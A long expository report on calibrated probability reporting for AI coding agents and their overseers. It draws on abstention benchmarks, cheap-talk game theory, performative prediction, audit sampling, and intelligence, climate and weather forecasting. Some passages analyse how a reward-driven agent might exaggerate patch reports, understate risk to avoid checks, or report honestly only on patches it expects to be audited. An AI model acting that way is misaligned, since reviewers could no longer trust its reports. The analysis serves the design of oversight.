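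By autumn 2026, at least one prominent ranking penalized wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, has a net score that falls with wrong answers but not with refusals, and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. This amounts to a confidence threshold of 50% for answering. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis' overall index in November 2026 gave 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding wrong answers.

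### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Changing the grading gives developers a reason to build models that abstain well, but it does not ensure that a model will follow a threshold in its instructions. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time.

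In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, four newer models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The experiment also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would discourage a developer from adopting it. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty.

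A model can abstain more often without applying the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With the threshold at 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models still barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it, so poor knowledge of their own accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. To find out whether an agent follows a threshold, an overseer therefore has to vary it and see whether the agent's decisions change.

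Training can make models respond better to penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models with different penalties. On hard mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. A single model trained to adjust to a penalty stated in its instructions responded only weakly to changes in that penalty.

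*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces one such failure to the way a common training method scales rewards. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 3, the rewards of 1 and −3 become 1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards of 1 and −9 also become 1 and −1, so the model gets the same signal at both confidence targets. The researchers removed the division and scaled down all rewards at high targets to keep training stable. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. An overseer who asked for 90%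 accuracy would still have received about nine points less.

### Reporters whose interests differ from the reader's

A report can also be unreliable because the reporter gains from being believed. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever a reviewer accepts its patch. The agent then does best if the reviewer trusts each patch slightly more than it deserves, and a reviewer who knows this will discount the agent's reports.

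Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this situation for a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth.

In the simplest version of the model, the agent knows a number that the reviewer does not, and that number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In this example, it is the chance that a patch works. The reviewer chooses a level of trust and wants it to equal that chance. The agent wants the level to be higher than that chance by a fixed bias b, here 0.05. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the one it prefers.

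Exact reports cannot stay credible in this setting. If the reviewer believed every number, the agent would add 5 points to each. Once the reviewer learned to subtract 5, the agent would gain by adding 10, and so on. Coarse grades can stay credible because overstating by one grade would raise the reviewer's trust by more than the agent wants.

A grade tells the reviewer only which interval the patch falls in, so the reviewer will choose that interval's midpoint. If a patch is exactly on the boundary between two grades, the agent must be indifferent between them, so the two midpoints must be equally far from the agent's preferred level, which is the boundary plus b. Half the upper interval's width minus b must then equal half the lower interval's width plus b, so each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it, or 0.2 wider here.

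With three grades, the widths are w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so w is about 0.13 and the cut points are near 0.13 and 0.47. Four grades would need widths that add up to 4w + 1.2, which is more than 1, so the agent can credibly convey at most three grades. Equilibria with fewer grades also exist, including one in which the reviewer ignores the agent.

The top grade is the least informative. It covers every patch with a chance of working between 47% and 100%, so the reviewer can only estimate each one's chance at about 73%. If the reviewer merges patches unread only when that chance is above 80%, no grade would justify doing so. Even so, three grades reduce the reviewer's average squared error by about 81% compared with having no report. The number of possible grades falls as the bias grows, from seven at a bias of 0.01 to one at 0.25 or more, and a single grade conveys nothing.

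Whether this model fits a trained AI system depends on how the system came to write its reports. Some overconfident agents lack information about which of their patches work, and changing their incentives would not supply it. Others may have picked up a fixed habit of exaggeration in training. A reviewer can use past records to correct for this habit, because the agent will not respond by exaggerating more. The model fits better if the agent is still being trained on reviewers' reactions. A reward for accepted patches would then favour whatever wording gets past the reviewers' latest correction, even if the agent never reasons about the reviewers.

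The model also assumes that sending a message carries no penalty in itself and that the receiver cannot verify it. These assumptions often fail for claims about competence and conduct, since tests and logs can expose inaccurate claims and a developer can penalize them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of model with a second branch of theory, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A summary that a reviewer will compare with a complete log is closer to that second case.

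Alignment claims come closest to what game theorists call cheap talk, because clean logs cannot prove them. A system with harmful aims might gain as much from claiming "I would never delete a failing test" as a system with good ones. If both would make the claim, the overseer learns nothing about a system's aims from it.

The theory suggests removing the conflict of interest where possible, for example by rewarding a system for accurate reports separately from whether its work is accepted. An overseer can also tie reports to evidence and have somebody check it. If neither is possible, the overseer learns no more by asking for exact percentages than by asking for a few grades.

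### Reports that change what they predict

Now suppose the agent can calculate the chance of failure exactly and has no incentive to get its patches accepted. A patch fails 30% of the time without review and 3% of the time with review, because the reviewer repairs most faults. The team reviews every patch with a reported chance of failure above 20%.

If the agent reports a failure probability above 20%, the team reviews the patch, which then fails only 3% of the time. If it reports 20% or less, the team merges the patch unread, and it fails 30% of the time. No report can therefore match the failure rate that results from it.

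A proper scoring rule does not solve this. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the agent's expected score is 0.0291 plus the squared distance between its report and 3% if the patch gets a review. Without a review, it is 0.21 plus the squared distance between its report and 30%. If the agent must report a whole percentage, its best choice is 21%, which triggers a review and gives an expected score of about 0.06. Its best report without triggering a review is 20%, which gives 0.22. Patches reported at 21% will then fail 3% of the time, so the agent's records will make it look too pessimistic, although 21% is below the 30% failure rate that made the review necessary.

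*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the general problem of predictions that affect their own outcomes. A prediction is a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. If outcomes change smoothly with the prediction, at least one fixed point exists, but it generally does not get the best expected score.

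Suppose, for example, that the team reviews each patch with a probability equal to its reported chance of failure. A report of p leads to a failure rate of 0.30 − 0.27p. The only fixed point, where the report equals the actual failure rate, is about 24%, but the system gets its best Brier score by reporting about 28%, when the actual rate is about 22%. Overstating the risk brings more reviews, which make the outcome easier to predict, and this improves the score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

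There can also be several fixed points. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for 10% or 90% and 0.24 for 60%. The score therefore gives the AI a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer 10%, which probably spares the bank, to 90%, which probably ruins it.

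Choosing a different scoring rule helps only partly. For events with two possible outcomes, the researchers proved that some rules can keep the error as small as desired if small changes in the prediction have a limited effect on the outcome. But these rules must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this. Even the two-outcome guarantee doesn't cover a sharp review threshold, because raising the prediction from 20% to 21% changes the failure rate by 27 points.

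Another approach is to score each new prediction against the outcomes that the previous one produced. Repeating this can lead to a fixed point where one exists. The team's 20% threshold leaves no fixed point, and the agent would alternate between reporting 30% and 3%.

A better remedy for code review is for the overseer to ask for the probability that the patch would fail if used as it stands. The right answer is then 30% whether or not anybody reviews the patch. This is also the probability that a reviewer should compare with the checking threshold.

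The new definition works only if the overseer scores reports against it correctly. The team should keep the original version of each reviewed patch and record whether that version was broken, instead of whether the repaired version later failed. Recording this is easy if the review or an automated test reveals the original fault. It is harder if the event involves other people, as in the bank run, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues describe related proposals in which the forecaster predicts a situation it cannot influence, or the decision-maker sometimes acts at random. For code, the team could occasionally test a patch as submitted, whatever the agent reported.

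### Failures among work that nobody checks

Even a well-defined event may go unobserved. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 patches and flags 200 as risky. Reviewers check the flagged patches and find that 60 are broken. They merge the other 800 unread, and 40 of these are also broken, but no one has noticed yet.

The agent flagged 60 of the 100 broken patches, but the team's records contain only those 60 failures, so the agent appears to have caught every broken patch. The records would look the same if 4 or 140 of the unflagged patches were broken instead of 40. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It can arise when only patients with a positive result on a first test go on to a more reliable one.

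The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged patches too. If their failure rate is r, and the team wants a 95% chance of estimating it to within a margin m, the approximate number of audits is

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m².

For a failure rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 audits. Halving the margin to 1 point would take four times as many. The formula assumes a large or continuing supply of patches. If the team cares only about this batch of 800, about 291 audits are enough, since each audit leaves fewer unchecked patches.

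A busy team doing five audits a night would need about three months to reach 456, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Claims about rare failures can require even more audits. If the true failure rate is 1%, 300 audits will find no failures about 5% of the time, so it takes about 300 audits without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

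The team can audit some kinds of unflagged patches more often than others. It could check one in ten patches that affect payments and one in fifty that change only the wording of a menu. To estimate the overall failure rate, it would count each broken payment patch it found as ten and each broken menu patch as fifty. This puts more effort where failures do the most harm without distorting the estimate, as long as every patch has a known chance of being audited. The estimate will be too low, however, if reviewers miss faults. If they find only half, a true failure rate of 5% will look like 2.5%.

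Random audits also remove an incentive to avoid checks on risky work. Suppose the developer trains the agent on the Brier score but can calculate it only for patches that somebody checks, and gives unchecked patches a zero, the best possible score. An agent that believes a patch has a 30% chance of failure expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 30% and triggers a check. If it reports 20%, it avoids the check and scores zero.

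If the team instead audits a random 5% of unflagged patches and multiplies each of their scores by 20, the expected score for reporting 20% becomes 0.22, and the honest report is again better, but only by 0.01. The multiplication makes individual scores vary widely, because a broken patch reported at 20% would add 12.8 if audited. The agent must also be unable to tell which patches the team will audit, or it could report honestly on those and understate the risk on the rest.

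## The record of weather, climate and intelligence services

Weather forecasters, climate scientists and intelligence analysts all give probabilities to people who have to act on them. They differ in how soon they find out whether they were right. A rain forecaster knows the next day. An intelligence analyst may wait months for an answer or never get a clear one, and a climate scientist projecting the climate of 2100 will probably not live to find out.

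### From "serious possibility" to fixed ranges

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned in a formal estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for other intelligence officers, that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the agencies had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

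The board had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" but not on what probability it meant. Nobody could have scored the estimate afterwards, because the phrase is compatible with both an attack and no attack.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such phrases fixed meanings. They first listed eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but decided that the evidence behind most estimates could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands: "almost certain" (93% ± 6 points), "probable" (75% ± 12), "chances about even" (50% ± 10), "probably not" (30% ± 10) and "almost certainly not" (7% ± 5). They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and did not allow it to be modified by words such as "serious".

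Some colleagues objected that Kent's scheme gave language a false precision. Kent called them "poets", but conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. He gave up on a binding vocabulary. Other specialists used the same words differently, and photo-interpreters said "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable". Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

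The Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in 1976. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the idea to two of the agency's directors, who thought analysts should be able to use numbers if weather forecasters could. For several months, selected reports carried a percentage for each judgment and a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few found the letters very useful, so the agency kept only the percentages.

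The percentages lasted perhaps three years. According to Marchio, the officials who had pushed for them left, and some analysts feared that a number would make a hunch look like a measurement. One analyst from the period also blamed poor training and the failure to track how often the judgments proved right. Without that record, neither analysts nor readers could know whether events the agency called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

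Pressure for common standards returned after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, is a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to choose from seven terms or their listed synonyms, each with a numerical range. NATO doctrine uses five terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own seven-term scale.

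| Term (wording varies slightly) | US directive | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, virtually certain | 95-99% | no such term | 99-100% |
| Very likely, highly likely | 80-95% | over 90% | 90-100% |
| Likely | 55-80% | 60-90% | 66-100% |
| Even chance, about as likely as not | 45-55% | 40-60% | 33-66% |
| Unlikely | 20-45% | 10-40% | 0-33% |
| Very unlikely, highly unlikely | 5-20% | under 10% | 0-10% |
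| Almost no chance, exceptionally unlikely | 1-5% | no such term | 0-1% |

An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" to a US intelligence analyst and "likely" to a NATO analyst. An event with a 58% chance is "likely" on the US scale but roughly even on the scales used by NATO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers therefore need to know which scale the writer used, and an AI system trained on text from all three institutions has no single meaning of "likely" to learn.

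Issuing a scale does not ensure that anyone uses it. In The Cipher Brief, a practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a "tiny percentage" applied the US framework. The practitioner also complains that its narrow bands force analysts to draw overly fine distinctions about human behaviour. This is one person's experience, but the complaint is similar to Kent's reason for abandoning eleven categories.

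### Likelihood and analytic confidence

An analyst may put the chance of a coup at 50% after months of good reporting from inside the army, or because there is almost no information. In the second case, one new report could change the estimate a lot. The US directive therefore has analysts describe both the likelihood of the event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment, which depends on the sources, the reasoning and their grasp of the topic. It forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two in a statement such as "we have high confidence that an attack is likely".

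Separating likelihood from confidence has worked poorly in practice. In a 2019 paper released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, found that agencies defined the confidence levels differently and that senior readers struggled to tell what they meant. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". The researchers also argued that the two judgments rest on much the same factors. An analyst could sensibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not with low confidence that it "almost certainly will invade", because only strong evidence could justify near-certainty.

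A confidence level is also harder to check than a likelihood. Stated likelihoods can be compared with outcomes to see whether they are calibrated, but no single outcome or simple count shows that "moderate" was the right confidence level. One could test whether high-confidence probabilities are more accurate than low-confidence ones, or change less with new evidence. The National Intelligence University paper says that years of revised guidance had not shown that confidence levels give accurate insight into uncertainty, and it lists abandoning them as an option.

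### What scoring intelligence forecasts has shown

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not systematically track their accuracy. One exception is a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. Its 15 analysts attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in internal versions of their reports, but the finished versions omitted them. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts from 2005 to 2011.

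About 94% of the analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the AUROC was 0.94. The Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always stating the base rate. Miscalibration added only 0.016 to the score, mostly because the analysts were underconfident. Events they called probable happened more often than they stated, and events they called improbable happened less often. They were most cautious about hard questions and about those that mattered most to policy makers.

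Mandel and Barnes found that replacing 75% with 90%, 90% with 100%, and so on for the other values cut the typical gap between stated and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, they derived the correction from the same forecasts they tested it on, and they warn other organisations not to copy it without studying their own records. They also point out that regular readers may have already learned to adjust for the analysts' caution, in which case an unannounced correction would make those readers overconfident. Replacing 90% with 100% also brings back the risk of an infinite logarithmic score.

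The scores cover only the clearest forecasts. The researchers excluded about 16% of the unit's unconditional forecasts because wording such as "could" or "might" was too vague to translate into a number, and about 20% of the rest because their outcomes were ambiguous. When they treated the vague forecasts as 50%, the Brier score rose to 0.097, which is still far better than forecasting the base rate.

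*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same team, found no support for the idea that easy questions were the main reason for this record. The study scored 2,013 forecasts in which the analysts had used verbal probabilities, which the researchers translated into numbers, and again found good calibration and discrimination along with underconfidence.

Evidence from the United States is less favorable. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, posted 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports on an internal prediction market, where intelligence staff traded shares in possible outcomes. Because the reports contained no numbers, experienced analysts read them and inferred the probability of each forecast. The market's probabilities were, on average, 11 points closer to the outcomes than the inferred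 ones. Reading the reports did not, on average, make the readers' own forecasts more accurate.

*Too soon to tell*, a published reply, disputes the conclusion that the market was more accurate. It also argues that a direct comparison could not easily explain such a difference, partly because report writers are under far more pressure to answer for their judgments than market traders are. Another limitation of the design is that if a report's writers believed 85% and readers inferred 65%, the error counts against the report even though the writers' judgment may have been sound. That error would still mislead an overseer who receives only the report.

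The same professions do much worse when they answer quickly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed the survey answers of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Asking officials to express their uncertainty in words instead of numbers made no meaningful difference, but two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

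The two studies tested different people, and these officials answered questions that researchers had chosen, so comparing the studies cannot show what caused the difference. The Canadian forecasts came from specialists who wrote about their own regions, consulted colleagues and had to defend each number to a manager. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to answer to sceptical readers encourages caution. If they are right, how a probability is produced matters as much as who produces it, and a record of reviewed forecasts is weak evidence about the same people's first impressions.

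### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's rules for reporting uncertainty grew more uniform over time. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the panel, says that only the physical scientists used formal uncertainty language in the first assessment. The third introduced common guidance, which authors adapted chapter by chapter, and in the fourth each of the three working groups could choose its own approach. The chapter reports that an outside review criticised the lack of a common standard, and that a guidance note written in 2010 was then used for both the fifth and sixth assessments.

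Under that note, authors first judge the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far experts agree. They combine these judgments into a confidence level from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence also supports a probability, based on statistical analysis or a formal survey of experts, they can express it with a term from the likelihood scale.

Unlike the US and NATO bands, the IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap. "Likely" means a chance of 66-100%, so everything "very likely" is also "likely". This suits claims whose authors can defend only a lower limit on the probability, but it makes underconfidence hard to detect. If 97 of 100 claims marked "likely" came true, the result would fit the IPCC's range, whereas on the US scale it would show that analysts should have used a stronger term. A range 34 percentage points wide is also little help to a reader who has to judge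 whether a risk exceeds the threshold for checking.

Even with one guidance note, authors have not applied the language uniformly. *Uncertainty* describes inconsistent use of the formal terms and cites researchers who find the underlying concepts of risk and uncertainty unclear. It also describes disputes from 2021, when government delegates approved a summary of the sixth assessment line by line. Germany asked why the authors had called it "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land will keep warming more than the ocean surface. The authors replied that natural variability could temporarily mask the difference. In another passage, Saudi Arabia's delegates wanted to keep the word "main" and opposed "dominant", which they said was not part of the IPCC's calibrated language. They also argued that "more than 50%" corresponds to "likely", not "very likely".

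A required vocabulary can also lead people to leave out whatever they cannot express in it. In the fourth assessment, authors could not put reliable numbers on a rapid loss of polar ice, so they left it out of their range for sea-level rise and noted the omission. Anyone who planned sea defences from that range alone would have missed the most dangerous possibility. The later guidance encouraged authors to describe unlikely but severe outcomes. An AI agent that must give one percentage per patch could likewise leave out a fault that it thinks improbable but that would delete a customer's data.

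Most of the IPCC's important claims cannot yet be scored. Some concern the end of the century, and many depend on how much greenhouse gas the world emits. Others, such as the share of past warming that humans caused, will never have a single observable outcome. The IPCC relies instead on a "traceable account", which lets readers follow each statement in a summary back to the evidence and reasoning in the chapters. Other experts can then challenge a judgment, but the account cannot show whether the claims are calibrated.

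### Rain forecasts and what they refer to

US forecasters have told the public the chance of rain since the 1960s. In official forecasts, this is the probability that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall at a given place during a stated period. Mandel and Barnes cite studies of these forecasts and name meteorologists among the few kinds of expert who are very well calibrated. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day about a precisely defined event, and they soon learn the result. Physicians and lawyers often lack one or more of these advantages.

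Even with good feedback, forecasters may be poorly calibrated if they also want something other than accuracy. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of a commercial broadcaster's forecasts for 42 US locations. Forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but overall the company overstated the chance of rain, especially in the warmer months. Bickel and Kim attributed errors near the ends of the probability scale to the company's forecasting procedure. A commercial motive is also plausible, since customers are more likely to complain about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need, but comparing forecasts with rainfall cannot show whether that motive affected the forecasts.

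A forecaster who overstates the chance of rain, for whatever reason, is in effect choosing the level of risk at which customers act. That may suit someone who hates getting wet, but it misleads a farmer who needs a dry day to cut hay and would have accepted the true risk. Similarly, if an AI developer inflated every reported chance of failure to be safe, reviewers who had already set a low threshold for checking would check too much.

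People can also misunderstand a well-calibrated probability when the forecast doesn't state what it refers to. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast means. The standard meaning is that it rains on 30% of days with similar conditions. A majority chose this meaning only in New York. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan rated it the least appropriate option. Their most common interpretation was that it would rain 30% of the time, followed by rain over 30% of the area.

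The study illustrates the reference-class problem. A probability for a single event corresponds to a frequency only within some group of similar cases, and most events belong to several such groups. If 80% of a coding agent's one-line fixes work but only 50% of its changes to payment code do, a one-line fix to payment code belongs to both groups, and neither figure is automatically right. The agent may have good reason to say 65%, but a reviewer can test that number only by collecting other patches the agent rated at 65%, or other one-line fixes to payment code, and counting how many work. The report also has to define "works", as the rain forecast defines rain, because a patch can pass the existing tests and still cause a fault within six months.

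### Whether false alarms cost trust

About three in four US tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado. A 25% chance still justifies a warning if failing to shelter from a tornado does more than four times as much harm as sheltering for nothing. But people who have sheltered for nothing several times may ignore the next warning.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with 12-29% more expected deaths, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between tornadoes and places. They did not observe whether people had ignored warnings, though, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways missing from the records.

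Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and reached a different conclusion. The actual share of false alarms in a respondent's county did not predict whether the person reported taking shelter. Respondents also thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm share were unrelated to the actual share. The study's weakness is that it relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, which may differ from what they do when a siren sounds.

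Neither tornado study shows how a code reviewer would react to repeated warnings about sound patches. Most residents receive few tornado warnings a year and may never learn whether one was false, while a reviewer who checks 30 flagged patches a night will quickly notice if 24 of them are fine. If patches are worth checking when they have at least a 20% chance of being broken, that is an acceptable result for patches near the threshold. Telling the reviewer in advance to expect about four sound patches for every broken one could keep these false alarms from looking like errors, although the tornado studies did not test this.

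### What carries over to AI systems

Competence claims about routine tasks most resemble rain forecasts. A coding agent that submits 100 patches a night, each with a forecast, produces as many forecasts in 15 nights as Mandel and Barnes collected over about six years, and tests settle many of the outcomes within minutes. Developers and overseers can therefore measure and correct calibration, provided they define the event beforehand and keep the results. The intelligence record shows that an organisation can easily fail to do this even when it has the forecasts. Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent can be replaced by a new model version before its record is long enough to measure calibration, and its reports can change which patches people repair.

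AI models may not share the Canadian analysts' caution. The analysts had to defend their judgments to managers, and their reputations were at stake. An AI model faces similar pressure only if its developers build it into training, and rewards for pleasing users may make the model less cautious.

An agent might give each of two patches an 80% chance of being correct, one after running the full test suite and the other after only reading the code. The reviewer needs to know the difference, but the US agencies' trouble with analytic confidence suggests that "moderate confidence" would convey it badly. "I ran the full test suite" is more informative, and the reviewer can check this conduct claim against the log.

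Claims about rare disasters, long-term effects and a system's aims are more like those the IPCC makes. Their truth becomes known late or never, and there may be no similar past cases from which to compute a frequency. A system's good calibration on code patches does not show that it is reliable when it says it is 99% sure it would never disable a safety check. For such claims, overseers can ask for a traceable account of the evidence and have people or systems with different sources of information examine it.

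## Experiments on how readers understand probability words and numbers

An official scale defines what writers mean by "likely", but readers may interpret the word differently. To measure the difference, experimenters show people a sentence containing a probability term and ask what probability the writer had in mind. They then compare the answers with the range the scale gives for that term.

### Readers of climate reports

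In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers at an American university 13 sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them reworded. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values the report's authors could have meant. One group had no guide, and another could click a button to open the IPCC's scale. The rest saw a numerical range in brackets beside each probability term.

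A quarter of the participants put "very likely" below 70%, although the IPCC uses it for chances above 90%. Among people who saw only words in the sentences, the median answer was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". When the sentences also included ranges, the medians were 24% and 17%, respectively, and the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell from 53% to 41%.

Even with the right range on the screen, 41% of answers were wrong, perhaps partly because of how the sentences were worded. Three of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", including one about how unlikely it was that heat waves would not become more frequent. A reader who loses track of the negatives could easily answer at the wrong end of the scale.

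*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger survey, with nearly 11,000 responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. In every sample, people again read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When participants had a link to the scale, 27% of their best estimates fell within the official ranges, compared with 40% when the sentences included the ranges. Agreement improved most for the extreme terms, rising from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". Including the ranges also made interpretations more similar across languages.

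These percentages depend on the width of the official ranges. The four terms cover 10, 33, 34 and 10 points of the probability scale, so a number picked at random would fall in the right range about 22% of the time. Readers with a linked table did only slightly better than that. But this measure counts every miss equally, so someone who reads "very likely" as 88% scores the same as someone who reads it as 20%.

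### Tables, tooltips and brackets

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested more ways of showing the numerical range for each probability term. They used the US directive's scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They gave eight statements from US intelligence reports to 924 people, about half of them in Australia. Some participants could click through to the full table, some could hover over a term to see its range in a tooltip, and some saw the range in brackets. A control group had no guide.

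Their main measure compares the reader's whole range with the official one. It divides the length the two ranges share by the distance from their lowest bound to their highest. Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1-15%, while the official range is 5-20%. The ranges share 10 percentage points (5% to 15%) and together span 19 (1% to 20%), so the score is 10/19, or 53%. If the ranges do not touch, the score is negative.

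| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Tables and tooltips helped little, mainly because many people didn't use them. Fewer than half of the participants given a link to the table clicked it, and those who did clicked it for an average of two of the eight statements. Just under half of those with a tooltip reported using it. Among people who used the guide at least once, the overlap was 44% with a table and 49% with a tooltip, well below the result for brackets. A code reviewer with 100 reports to read is probably no more likely to open a separate key.

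Overlap scores can understate how well readers understood a term, so an overlap of 66% does not mean that two thirds of readers understood it. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 85-90% has understood the US scale, where it means 80-95%, but scores only 33% because their range covers 5 of the scale's 15 percentage points. A more lenient measure divides the shared length by the length of the reader's own range, which gives this person 100%. Rescoring the same answers this way raised agreement, but brackets kept their advantage. None of these measures shows whether a misreading would move the probability across the reviewer's threshold for checking and so change a decision.

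The higher scores in this experiment do not show that readers understand intelligence reports better than climate reports. The US ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider than the IPCC's, so answers are more likely to fall within them, and the participants had already signed up to hear about a research project. Wintle and colleagues also found that people who were better with numbers agreed more closely with the scale.

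### Ranges without words

If brackets work because they contain numbers, the word before them may be unnecessary. An online experiment with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States tested this using NATO's scale. Participants read the scale, then a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some groups read that it was "likely" that half of the civilians would survive, some read that word with its range of 60-90%, and some read only the range. Other groups read "unlikely" or its range of 10-40%, and some forecasts were about half of the civilians dying instead of surviving.

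Readers who saw only a range agreed with the scale as well as those who saw a word and a range. Both groups did better than readers who saw only a word on all three measures: the share of best estimates inside the range, their distance from its midpoint, and the overlap. Among readers who saw only words, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, at or close to 50%, although everyone had just read the scale.

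Much of that result comes from people who answered 50%. About 11% of those who saw only a word gave 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimate, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. These people may not connect such words with numbers. The scenario may also have encouraged the answer, since "half" was the only quantity near the word they had to translate. Without the answers near 50%, the medians for both words moved into NATO's ranges, but readings of words were still closer to the middle than readings of bare ranges.

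Adding a word to a number can make readers' estimates less accurate. People reading about the side effects of a cancer treatment overestimated the risk after seeing "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when the word "common" came first. Readers could also misunderstand "likely (60-90%)" by taking the range as the writer's margin of error for this particular event, when it is really the definition of "likely". An agent might use this phrase both for a patch it gives a 62% chance of working and for one it gives 88%, and the reviewer could not tell them apart.

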